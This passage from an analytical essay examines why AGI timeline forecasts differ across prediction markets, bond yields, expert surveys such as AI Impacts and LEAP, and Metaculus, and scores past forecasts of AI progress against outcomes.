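Interest on positions would narrow the range, almost to nothing if the rate matched that on government bonds. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions as well as cash in 2024, but its rate varies, so buyers of a 2030 contract don't know how much interest they will earn.

Even with interest, traders have little incentive to correct a wrong price. Suppose a contract costs 45 cents and a trader is confident that the true chance is 55%, which would make the price badly wrong. Her expected profit is 22% over three and a half years, or about 6% a year before interest, and she has a 45% chance of losing her whole stake. Traders who follow AI closely can instead bet on questions that resolve within days, such as those about OpenAI's latest model. An undated column in The Information, apparently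 from December 2025, reported that bets on that model had reached nearly $10 million in the previous week.

The best-informed people are also not supposed to trade. Kalshi's rules bar anyone with material non-public information from trading the any-company contract, and according to The Information, companies have been rushing to stop employees from betting on what they learn at work. These restrictions protect other traders but keep insiders' knowledge out of the price. The loss is especially large for an announcement contract, because a handful of executives at OpenAI will decide the outcome.

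Prices are also distorted because a dollar may be worth less to traders after AGI arrives. If AGI makes everyone rich, winning a bet on it brings little benefit, and if AGI causes a catastrophe, there may be no way to collect. A trader who thinks AGI is 50% likely, but expects the payout to be worthless in a fifth of those cases, should pay only 40 cents for a $1 contract. This pushes prices below people's true estimates. People who fear losing their jobs to AI and buy the contract as insurance push prices up, but by less. Both effects are probably modest for Kalshi's contracts, since a company could announce AGI while the economy and the value of a dollar are still normal. They would be much larger for a contract on AI that transformed the world.

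Manifold uses play money, so its traders don't have to tie up savings, but they risk only their standing on the site. Its markets can also be tiny; its copy of Metaculus's general AI question, which gave an "expected" date of 2036, had only 23 traders. The Information reported that Manifold's users thought AGI was equally likely to arrive before or after 2036. If this refers to the same figure, the column mistook an average for a median and made Manifold look more sceptical than it was. On the larger market *AGI When?*, with about 1,100 traders, one user added up the probabilities through 2029 and got 62%, while the page displayed 2031. Another user explained that the page showed a weighted average. Even that average is inexact, because traders treat the last option, 2049, as covering every later year.

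### Who chooses to forecast

Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and the AGI questions attract people who already consider AGI a serious prospect. People who find the idea silly are unlikely to enter a probability curve that extends to 2199. This selection very likely makes the median earlier, although the size of the effect is unknown. Forecasters' scores on other questions can't correct for it, because someone who forecasts elections well may still share the assumptions of people drawn to AGI questions.

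It is also unclear how many users answer the question as written, and the published median combines answers based on different readings of it. Some users clearly read the detailed rules, like the Manifold trader who bet on the Atari game. Others may see the words "general AI" and enter the year when they expect something they would call AGI. Critics have complained that the medians should be much later if users took the rules on the Turing test and SAT training data literally. They could be right, but the medians would also make sense if users expected administrators to apply the rules generously, which is reasonable on a site that accepts a developer's credible statement.

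AI systems might eventually offer a way around the selection problem. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary forecasting questions. He sharply criticises prediction markets and Metaculus for covering few questions and using resolution criteria that invite gaming. An AI forecaster can answer any question, including one with a better definition of AGI, and doesn't choose questions by interest. But Alexander says researchers still need to find out how this skill declines on less traditional questions. An AI's success at predicting elections leaves doubt about whether it can predict AGI, as a human's does. The AI also learned much of what it knows about AGI from the writing of people who care about the topic.

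### The argument from interest rates

In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish looked for evidence in the market for long-term government bonds. Investors hold trillions of dollars of these bonds, so selection and thin trading are hardly a concern. The economists argued that if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon, real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation) would be much higher than they are.

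The reasoning starts from how people save. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has less reason to put money aside today, and more reason to borrow. Companies that foresee a boom want to borrow too. With fewer savers and more borrowers, interest rates have to rise. A standard formula for this is

*r* = *ρ* + *γg*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* measures people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. Halperin's rule of thumb, which Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports, is that each additional percentage point of growth adds about one point to real rates. This amounts to setting *γ* at 1. If growth rose from 2% to 10%, real rates would rise by about eight points.

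The argument also applies to disaster, because people who think AI may kill them have little reason to save for old age, and less saving again raises rates. So an investor who expects AGI soon should expect high real rates whether she thinks it will go well or badly. Low long-term rates would then mean that investors as a group expect neither outcome soon, and the 2023 analysis concluded that markets did not anticipate transformative AI for decades.

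Halperin prefers this evidence to share prices, which respond to too many other things. Roytburg reports that on the first trading day after Huang's September declaration, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while those of the data-centre company CoreWeave rose 15%. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, read CoreWeave's rise as a bet on OpenAI, on which the company depends heavily, rather than a judgement about AGI. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private at the time, so neither had a publicly traded share price. Competition might also leave AI companies with thin profits even if AI were transformative, and Halperin compares them to Uber and Lyft. The arrival of AGI could also push Nvidia's shares down by raising interest rates, which would reduce the present value of future profits.

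According to Roytburg, real rates have risen by three to four percentage points since 2021. Suppose investors put a 50% chance on AGI arriving in 2030 and adding eight points to growth from 2031 onwards. The extra growth would then cover about 26 of the next 30 years, which should add roughly 0.5 × 8 × 26/30 ≈ 3.5 points to the yield on a 30-year bond. This is close to the actual rise, so someone who looked only at the size of the change could conclude that bond investors had come to expect AGI soon.

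The timing counts against this reading. Real rates were exceptionally low in 2021, during the pandemic, and much of the increase came in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, as central banks raised rates to fight inflation. Halperin attributes part of the rise to AI investment. The largest cloud companies now invest about 2% of GDP a year, and their demand for money makes borrowing more expensive. He thinks real rates are still far below the level of around 10% that would fit the predictions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's chief executives.

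MIT economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to isolate the effect of AI news by examining bond yields around major model releases. They found that long-term Treasury yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average and stayed lower for weeks. Halperin, quoted in Roytburg's article, interprets this as a sign that the market "on average has been disappointed". The result doesn't fit the idea that each release persuades investors that explosive growth is near.

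But a fall in yields after a model release is weaker evidence about timelines than it seems. Prices react to the difference between what happened and what investors expected, so yields could fall even if investors expected AGI fairly soon, provided they had expected a better model. Yields would also fall if a release made investors less worried about catastrophe, since Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that this fear keeps rates up. People who expect AI to take their jobs may also save more, which lowers rates. The simple formula leaves this out because it treats the whole economy as one person who shares in all the growth.

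Halperin's explanation for why shares are unreliable creates another difficulty for bonds. He suggests that fear of AI-related risks could lead investors to sell shares and buy Treasuries and gold. That would raise the price of Treasuries and lower their yield, whereas according to the argument from interest rates, fear of extinction should raise it. Both effects are possible, because fear of a cyberattack or a crash makes people want safe assets and fear of extinction does not. But a bond yield then reflects several beliefs at once, much as a share price does.

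A more basic objection is that investors could be wrong. The usual answer is that anyone who knows better can profit by borrowing at today's low long-term rates or betting that bond prices will fall. But they profit only when other investors change their minds, and waiting can be expensive. The few thousand people with strong views about AGI also have far too little money to move the market for US government debt. Roytburg concludes that the market reflects the views of the general public rather than those of AI enthusiasts on X. If so, the market's size protects it from manipulation but doesn't make it well informed about AI.

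The most important limitation is that interest rates respond to growth, and AGI could arrive well before growth speeds up. Halperin helped run a survey of groups ranging from ordinary people to AI researchers, and most respondents expected AI to add about half a percentage point to GDP growth. By his rule of thumb, this would raise real rates by half a point, which is too little to distinguish from other influences on rates. An investor could believe that a system will pass every Metaculus test in 2030, expect businesses to take 15 years to reorganise around it, and still think today's bond prices are right. Halperin expects the next five years to resemble the dot-com boom, "but twice as fast and twice as hard".

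Bond yields are therefore decent evidence against explosive economic growth in the early 2030s, or at least evidence that few people with money are preparing for it. They provide little evidence about whether AI will be able to do most desk work by then. The people who build AI systems seem a better group to ask about that than traders or savers, and most of them give later dates than Metaculus does.

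## Why surveys of AI researchers give later dates

People who answer the AGI questions on Metaculus select themselves. Organisers of AI researcher surveys instead pick a population, such as everyone who published at certain conferences, and write to all of it. The researchers who reply usually expect AGI around the middle of the century, well after the Metaculus date. They may know the technology's limits better than forecasters do, or they may have thought less about the question. Some of the difference also comes from how the organisers word their questions and combine the answers.

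### Surveys from 1972 to 2024

Researchers have been forecasting human-level AI for half a century. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) cites a poll from about 1972 in which Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, asked 67 computer scientists how long it would take to build computers with adult human intelligence. 17% chose 20 years, which meant the early 1990s. The mood was very different at a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, where 41% of the 123 respondents thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would.

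Müller and Bostrom ran their own survey between late 2012 and spring 2013, with a much easier standard. Their "high-level machine intelligence" only had to carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They asked for the years by which it would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and the median answer for 50% was 2040. The 170 replies came from four groups:

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for 50% |
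|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of two AGI conferences | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 |

Participants in the AGI conferences gave 42% of the replies, which pulls the overall date towards 2040. All four groups answered the same question within about six months of each other, so the ten-year difference between the AGI enthusiasts and the most cited authors probably reflects who was asked, although only 29 of the most cited authors replied. The choice of average mattered even more. The mean answer was 2081, because respondents could pick any year up to 5000 and no answer could be early enough to balance the very late ones.

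AI Impacts adopted the name HLMI in 2016 but made the standard much harder, with every task in place of most professions and "better and more cheaply" in place of "at least as well". Its results so far:

| Round | Respondents | Year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (AI Impacts, 2022) first gave the 2022 figure as 2059. The forecast date hardly moved for six years, then came forward by 13 years in fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI Impacts also widened its pool from two publication venues to six for the 2023 survey, so the added researchers could account for some of the change. They probably don't account for most of it, since the wider pool gave much the same answers as before about the risk of human extinction.

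Müller and Bostrom had warned that predictions about AI tend to fall "in 25 years or so" no matter when one asks. Their own respondents' median was 27 years away, the 2023 researchers' date was 24 years away, and LEAP's 2050 was 24 years away when the panel gave it. The 2016 and 2022 rounds don't fit the pattern. It is still suspicious, because a date 25 years away is soon enough to be interesting but too distant for anyone to hold the respondent to it.

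AI Impacts ran a fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The title suggests that the dates have moved earlier again, but the page presenting the report lists no new years for HLMI or FAOL, and the figures in circulation are still 2047 and 2116. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the median respondent expected AI to need until about 2054 to solve a major open problem in mathematics, which it has since done. The answers were 21 months old when published, a long time given how quickly researchers had changed their minds between 2022 and 2023.

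*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a more recent survey wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI. We can't infer from this when they expect AGI, because a researcher could want that whether she expected AGI in 2030 or in 2060.

### Who replies to the researcher surveys

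For the 2023 round, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers and heard from 15% of them. A low response rate is a problem if people with unusual views are more likely to reply. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, describes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* how her team tried to prevent this. They mentioned only "the future of AI progress" in the invitation, paid people to take part and sent many reminders. About 95% of those who answered one question reached the end of the survey.

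Some of the remaining bias makes the dates somewhat too late, though Grace doesn't say by how much. Researchers who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected HLMI earlier, but were only 84% as likely to reply as the average researcher. AI safety researchers are probably more likely than others to take part, which could make the dates too early, but there aren't many of them. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of machines smarter than people.

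Most respondents are experts in building AI who have never seriously tried to forecast it, and they spend about 15 minutes on the survey. Katja Grace, who led the survey, recommends treating their forecasts as rough estimates.

### Two similar questions, 69 years apart

Since jobs consist of tasks, a consistent respondent would put the full automation of labour (FAOL) no later than HLMI. Respondents in 2023 put it 69 years later than HLMI. In 2022 the gap was over a century, with FAOL at 2164. When AI Impacts announced the 2023 results, it said the two questions got very different answers "as always".

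The wording of the questions must be producing the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, because AI Impacts assigns the questions at random and the two groups should therefore hold much the same views. The gap is much smaller at the early end. In 2023, the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, and those who answered the FAOL question gave FAOL a 10% chance by 2037. Both groups thought a surprisingly early arrival was possible, but the FAOL group allowed far more time for the last obstacles.

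One plausible reason is that respondents asked about "every task" picture a single very capable machine, while those asked about "every occupation" look for exceptions. Suppose a respondent thinks of ten difficult jobs, such as repairing the plumbing in old houses, and gives machines a 90% chance of mastering each by 2060. If the ten were independent, the chance of mastering all of them by then would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The same calculation applies to HLMI, because those jobs consist of tasks, but a respondent who pictures a single machine may not think to make it.

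If this explanation is right, the later date is the more careful estimate, which is a problem for anyone who quotes only 2047. But the FAOL respondents may have given too late a date, because the ten jobs aren't really independent. Whatever lets machines master the eighth job will probably help with the ninth.

Some FAOL respondents may also have misread the question as being about when jobs will disappear, much like the mistake Sarma and colleagues made in their review. Some HLMI respondents may instead have given dates that were too early, if they skimmed the definition and pictured a machine that was very good at desk work. Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *AI Impacts Survey* that HLMI is "a very high bar" because it covers all tasks and not just intellectual ones.

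These explanations are compatible, and nobody has measured how much each contributes. So even a single survey doesn't give one date for when AI researchers expect AGI.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

The dates also depend on how the question is framed. In 2023, AI Impacts got a date of about 2040 for a 50% chance of HLMI when it asked for years, and 2057 when it asked for probabilities. That difference is as large as the gap between the researchers' combined date of 2047 and the current Metaculus date.

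One possible cause is that researchers answer sincerely but without having worked out a probability curve beforehand. Suppose a researcher has only a vague sense that HLMI is a few decades off. If Grace's team asks when it will be 50% likely, she says "in 20 years" because it is a round number. If they ask how likely it is within 20 years, she says 20%, because a low probability seems suitably modest for such an extraordinary event.

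AI Impacts found in its earlier rounds that framing affected the answers, and it has kept both framings so that readers can see the effect. Most other surveys use only one. Müller and Bostrom asked for years and got 2040. The fairest comparison is with the AI Impacts survey a decade later, which also got 2040 when it asked for years. Its respondents were predicting something much harder, so researchers had become considerably more optimistic over the decade.

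### Turning answers into a single date

Adamczewski notes that fitting a curve to each respondent's three points requires judgement calls. These judgement calls matter most for respondents who never mention a 50% chance.

Take an invented respondent who gives HLMI a 10% chance within 20 years and a 30% chance within 40. Her answers stop well short of 50%, so the analyst has to extend the curve, and the extension depends on the type of curve. Two standard types, the Weibull and the lognormal, can both pass exactly through her two points:

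| Type of curve | Years until 50% | Years until 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 58 | 115 |
| Lognormal | 65 | 209 |

The two curves differ by a tolerable seven years at the 50% point, but by 94 years at the 90% point. The 94-year difference comes entirely from the analyst's choice of curve, because the respondent gave no estimates for the distant future. The late end of these forecasts therefore deserves very little trust, whichever curve the analyst picks. AI Impacts fits a third standard type, the gamma curve, which has only two adjustable numbers and so usually can't pass exactly through all three of a person's points.

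The method of combining the curves matters because researchers disagree so much. Suppose 40% of them think HLMI is 90% likely by 2060 and the rest think it is 10% likely. The mean probability is 42%, while the median is 10%. Taking the mean gives an earlier date when a confident minority expects HLMI soon and most researchers don't, as happens at the early end of the forecast. This helps explain why Adamczewski, who takes the median and merges HLMI with FAOL, gets a 50% year of 2073. AI Impacts' 2047 comes from one question and one way of averaging, and most reasonable alternatives give later dates.

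### LEAP's median of 2050

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked its members its AGI question between April 20 and May 11, 2026. Its experts include economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, so the panel's median doesn't represent only the people who build the systems. But it is much more recent than any date AI Impacts has published, and superforecasters answered the same question.

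LEAP's definition of AGI sets the bar at the 90th percentile of professionals, but a footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary describes a system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is much harder. Panellists presumably saw the 90th-percentile version, but any who had the footnote's version in mind would have given a later date.

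The median expert and the median superforecaster both put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. If AGI does arrive by then, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by 80% gives an overall chance of 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% halfway between those years, so the experts' unconditional median is about 2057. The same method gives a 25% chance by about 2042.

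This shortcut treats the median probability and the median date as if they belonged to one person. To see how much that could matter, take three invented panels of three people each. In every cell, the first number is a panellist's chance of AGI before 2100 and the second is her chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all before 2100:

| Panel | First member | Second member | Third member | Median chance by 2050 |
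|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% × 75% = 74% | 80% × 50% = 40% | 40% × 25% = 10% | 40% |
| B | 80% × 75% = 60% | 99% × 50% = 50% | 40% × 25% = 10% | 50% |
| C | 80% × 75% = 60% | 99% × 25% = 25% | 40% × 50% = 20% | 25% |

All three panels have a median of 80% for the first number and 50% for the second, so the shortcut gives 40% for each. The true median chance by 2050 is 40% for panel A, 50% for B and 25% for C. Panel A is the most natural case, because people who think AGI is likely also tend to expect it soon. The shortcut would be exact if that held without exception across LEAP. It surely doesn't, so the late 2050s are a reasonable estimate but not precise to the year.

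In the same survey, the institute asked experts how AI would rank by 2040 on Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale", which grades technologies by their effect on society. On average, they gave a 24% chance that AI would be on a par with agriculture and an 11% chance that it would be on a par with the rise of humans. The combined 35% chance of a transformation at least as great as agriculture is a little hard to reconcile with the conversion above, which gives only a little over 20% for AGI by 2040.

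These forecasts may be consistent with each other. The 35% is an average, which a minority of very high answers can raise, while the AGI figures are medians. Experts might also expect AI to transform society while still failing in a few occupations, or expect the panel to be slow to agree that AGI exists. Still, a reader who looked only at the AGI date would think these experts expect enormous change later than they do.

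### The misreported 23%

Like the AGI question, an earlier LEAP question asked panellists to predict one another's opinions, and the institute reported the answers wrongly.

That question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by 2030. Panellists predicted what share of the panel would say each scenario best matched reality. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The institute then wrote that experts saw a 23% *chance* of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

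A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that an expected share of votes isn't a probability. Two experts could both answer 23% while expecting different things. One is sure that AI in 2030 will fall between moderate and rapid, and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid, so she sees practically no chance that most of the panel will. The other thinks there is a 23% chance of a leap so obvious that everyone will call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. The only probability one can safely read from the figure is the chance that a randomly chosen panellist will pick "rapid".

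The institute accepted the criticism and rewrote the sentence in its report and its forum post *Introducing LEAP* to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The original wording had spread, though, and the technology blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025) told his readers in December that the average expert saw "only a 23% chance" of that scenario.

Readers also disagreed about what the scenarios described. The critic thought that even the slow one described AI that was nearly AGI, if not AGI outright. A commenter who had recommended a major grant to the institute replied that most of the capabilities in the slow scenario seemed pretty close to what already existed in 2025. When readers disagree this much, forecasting how a panel will vote on a scenario partly means guessing how other people will read it.

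The 2026 AGI question avoids the original mistake because panellists gave the probability that a majority would agree, so 80% can be treated as the probability of that vote. The institute's summary was less careful. Its heading gives a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050", leaving out both the vote and the condition that AGI arrives before 2100. Based on the panel's numbers, the chance by 2050 is closer to 40%.

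### Explaining the gap with Metaculus

A fair comparison uses forecasts from about the same time. In June 2026, a few weeks after LEAP's survey closed, the Metaculus median for general AI was February 2033 and its upper quartile was June 2041. The LEAP experts' overall chance doesn't reach 25% until about 2042. So Metaculus users put the chance of general AI by the early 2040s at three in four, while LEAP's experts put it at about one in four.

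Old data could explain part of the gap between Metaculus and the 2023 researchers, who answered before most of the recent progress, but it can't explain a gap between two forecasts made within weeks of each other. It may also make today's gap between Metaculus and LEAP look a bit wider than it is, because the Metaculus forecast has moved almost three years earlier since June, while LEAP's panel answered before the autumn's results in mathematics and METR's assessment of Anthropic. But the panel seems slow to change its mind. On the Technological Richter Scale, the experts who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026 raised their average by only 0.2 of a level, and superforecasters raised theirs by 0.4.

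Stricter definitions must explain part of the difference. LEAP requires a commercial product that can handle every desk occupation, while a system can meet Metaculus's criteria without doing any job. HLMI adds all physical work, for which robots are nowhere near ready. But if definitions were the main cause, LEAP's date should be well before HLMI's, because LEAP leaves out physical work, allows failure on 10% of tasks and tolerates a higher cost. LEAP's date is slightly later, 2050 against 2047, even with its condition in place and after respondents had seen two and a half more years of progress. LEAP also requires systems to beat highly skilled professionals, which should make its date later, but hardly by enough to offset HLMI's inclusion of all physical work. Respondents seem to react to the general idea of AGI at least as much as to the wording of the question.

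There is fairly strong evidence that the AI Impacts respondents answered inattentively. They gave FAOL and HLMI dates in an impossible order, and asking them for probabilities instead of years doubled their estimate of the wait. But inattention would make their answers erratic, and it's not obvious why it would make them late. It also doesn't explain the superforecasters' answers, since they forecast regularly and have good records on other subjects. They read the same definition as LEAP's experts and gave a conditional date only three years earlier. If careful forecasting were enough to produce a date around 2030, their date should have been much closer to Metaculus's.

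The remaining explanation is who was surveyed. In February 2026, two months before LEAP's survey, 59 leading figures in AI safety and existential risk gave a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI. Their definition used a 90% threshold, as LEAP's did, rather than HLMI's "every task". Their date matches the one on Metaculus that June and is 17 years before LEAP's, even without adjusting for LEAP's condition. The definitions were not identical, but the remaining differences seem unlikely to explain a 17-year gap. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, AGI enthusiasts and the most cited authors answered exactly the same question, and the enthusiasts' date was ten years earlier.

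Who was surveyed is probably the largest cause of the gap, followed by how AGI was defined. This doesn't tell an outsider which group to believe. People who work on AI safety may expect AGI early because they have studied the evidence for years, or they may have entered the field because they already expected it. The LEAP experts and the superforecasters have less of a stake in an early date, but they may be slower to notice when a trend speeds up. No survey about AGI can separate these possibilities while AGI is still in the future. However, the same groups have forecast nearer milestones, and many of those forecasts can already be checked.

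## Have forecasts of AI progress been too slow?

Since 2022, most forecasts of AI's progress on tests, in mathematics and in sales have been too slow, a few of them by decades. Forecasts that AI would transform work or become smarter than everyone by a given date have mostly been too fast. The forecasts that were too slow are a reason to expect AGI sooner only if whatever made forecasters underestimate progress on tests also makes them underestimate progress toward AGI.

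### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026, Todd compared a year and a half of forecasts, many of them his own, with what had happened. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and joined the LEAP panel that August.

| Measure | Todd's forecast | Other forecasters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | Mostly lower | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
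| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems | 23% by the end of 2026 | Lower on average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | About 3 hours by then | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of AI companies | $225 billion by the end of 2026 | $90 billion by then (superforecasters, for OpenAI and Anthropic) | $100 billion by July 2026 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
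| Share of work assisted by AI | 12% by 2027 | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |

By Todd's count, three of his five forecasts are within the ranges he gave, and the two misses (FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro) were both much too slow. Todd graded the forecasts himself, choosing which to revisit and deciding which unfinished ones were "on track", and the results support an article that readers had accused of repeating company hype. But he reports his misses prominently, and most of the outcomes are public numbers.

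The table's LiveCodeBench Pro row exaggerates the surprise because the benchmark's hard section has so few problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median LEAP expert, answering in late 2025, expected a best score on the hard problems of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% a few weeks after the survey closed. A commenter pointed out that there were only 15 problems, so the experts had in effect predicted two solved problems in 2026 and five by the end of 2030. Before GPT-5.2, each of the four best models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two of which none of those models had solved.

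The revenue total is uncertain too. In October, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) noted a news report that OpenAI's revenue was running $20 billion below earlier projections. The July total may still be right, but even if it was $20 billion too high, the correct figure would be $80 billion, with five months left before the superforecasters' deadline. Their forecast would very probably still have been too low, since Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of around $65 billion a year by September. Todd's own $225 billion looks more doubtful, and he says it may be too optimistic.

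Todd also finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. He thinks someone would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever the leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months. This rule is generous to the leaders, because a promise can take three times as long as stated and still count in their favour.

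He traces his own errors to two mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also misread low scores. When a model's score on a hard test goes from 2% to 4%, it is natural to expect 6% and then 8%. But early in a test's life, equal steps of progress tend to multiply the score, so the next two results are more likely to be around 8% and 16%. (The growth has to slow down again as the score approaches 100%.)

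Not everyone made these mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* checks the forecasts that 421 people gave in a survey at the start of 2025. Their median forecast for the top FrontierMath score by the end of the year was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. Todd and most of the LEAP panel gave lower numbers for a date twelve months later. The survey's respondents were too low on a cybersecurity test (62% against an actual 82%) and too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs (88% against 81%). The organisers recruited them mainly through posts on X and a monthly AI newsletter, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. So the people whose benchmark forecasts were too low were mostly the same kinds of people who give late dates for AGI, which is some evidence for putting more trust in people who give earlier ones.

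But even this group underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year, but the total was $30.4 billion.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives a longer view. For four months, ending on October 31, 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. One question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives the median answers:

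| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The last row comes from just five people. The superforecasters' numbers come from about 30 people and weren't very stable. In a survey shortly after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, lower than the chance they had given for 2050. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the economy as much as that would. Bostrom might accept less than that as AGI, but the gap is still large for a change of wording.

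Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how likely each group had thought the results that AI actually achieved:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
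| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the superforecasters' probabilities were correct, the chance of all four results occurring would be between about 1 in 32,000 and 2.3%. The lower figure assumes that the results were unrelated, and the higher one assumes that the other three would always happen whenever the Olympiad gold did. The results are clearly related, because a better language model does better on every test, so the lower figure is too low. The same calculation for the experts gives a range from 1 in 500 to 8.6%. Bad luck is therefore a poor explanation for the superforecasters' record and a barely plausible one for the experts'.

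The same people were much too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, against forecasts of $4.50 and $3.50. So these forecasters don't underestimate technological progress in general. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend. Combining their forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but still not beyond the program's.

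### Wrong by decades about mathematics

The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to take about 29 years, until about 2054, to solve major open problems in mathematics such as the Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The generalised Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

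Models had been working through lesser problems for months. In July, as Fortune reported, a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to settle the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known question in algebra.

LEAP's panel did slightly better than the researchers. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. An expert who gave that forecast didn't expect this to happen in 2026, but the result doesn't contradict the forecast. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027 and calls this "woefully off". He had thought the gap between solving hard problems with known answers and coming up with new ideas might be larger. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who got it right. He predicted world-class AI mathematicians within a year or so, a forecast Marcus called "pure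 fantasy".

Even now, a forecasting question can make the milestone look distant. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) has a median forecast of December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. The question requires that an AI work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the proof. A mathematician guided the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and journals can take years, so the date partly reflects how long academic publishing takes.

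Forecasters also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to match the best human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it in one to two. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that this had probably happened, slightly sooner than even Cowen expected.

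### The forecasts that were too fast

Company leaders have a worse record when somebody holds them to a deadline. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, and of the five it had settled by September only one came true. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI's Sam Altman expected agents to join the workforce that year. The site marks all three as missed. (The hit was the Olympiad gold medal, which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had bet on.)

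The other miss was by Geoffrey Hinton, a scientist who pioneered neural networks. In 2016 he said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. But the number of US radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. Grading this as a miss is a judgement call, because Hinton's prediction was about what AI could do, while the site graded it on how many radiologists had jobs.

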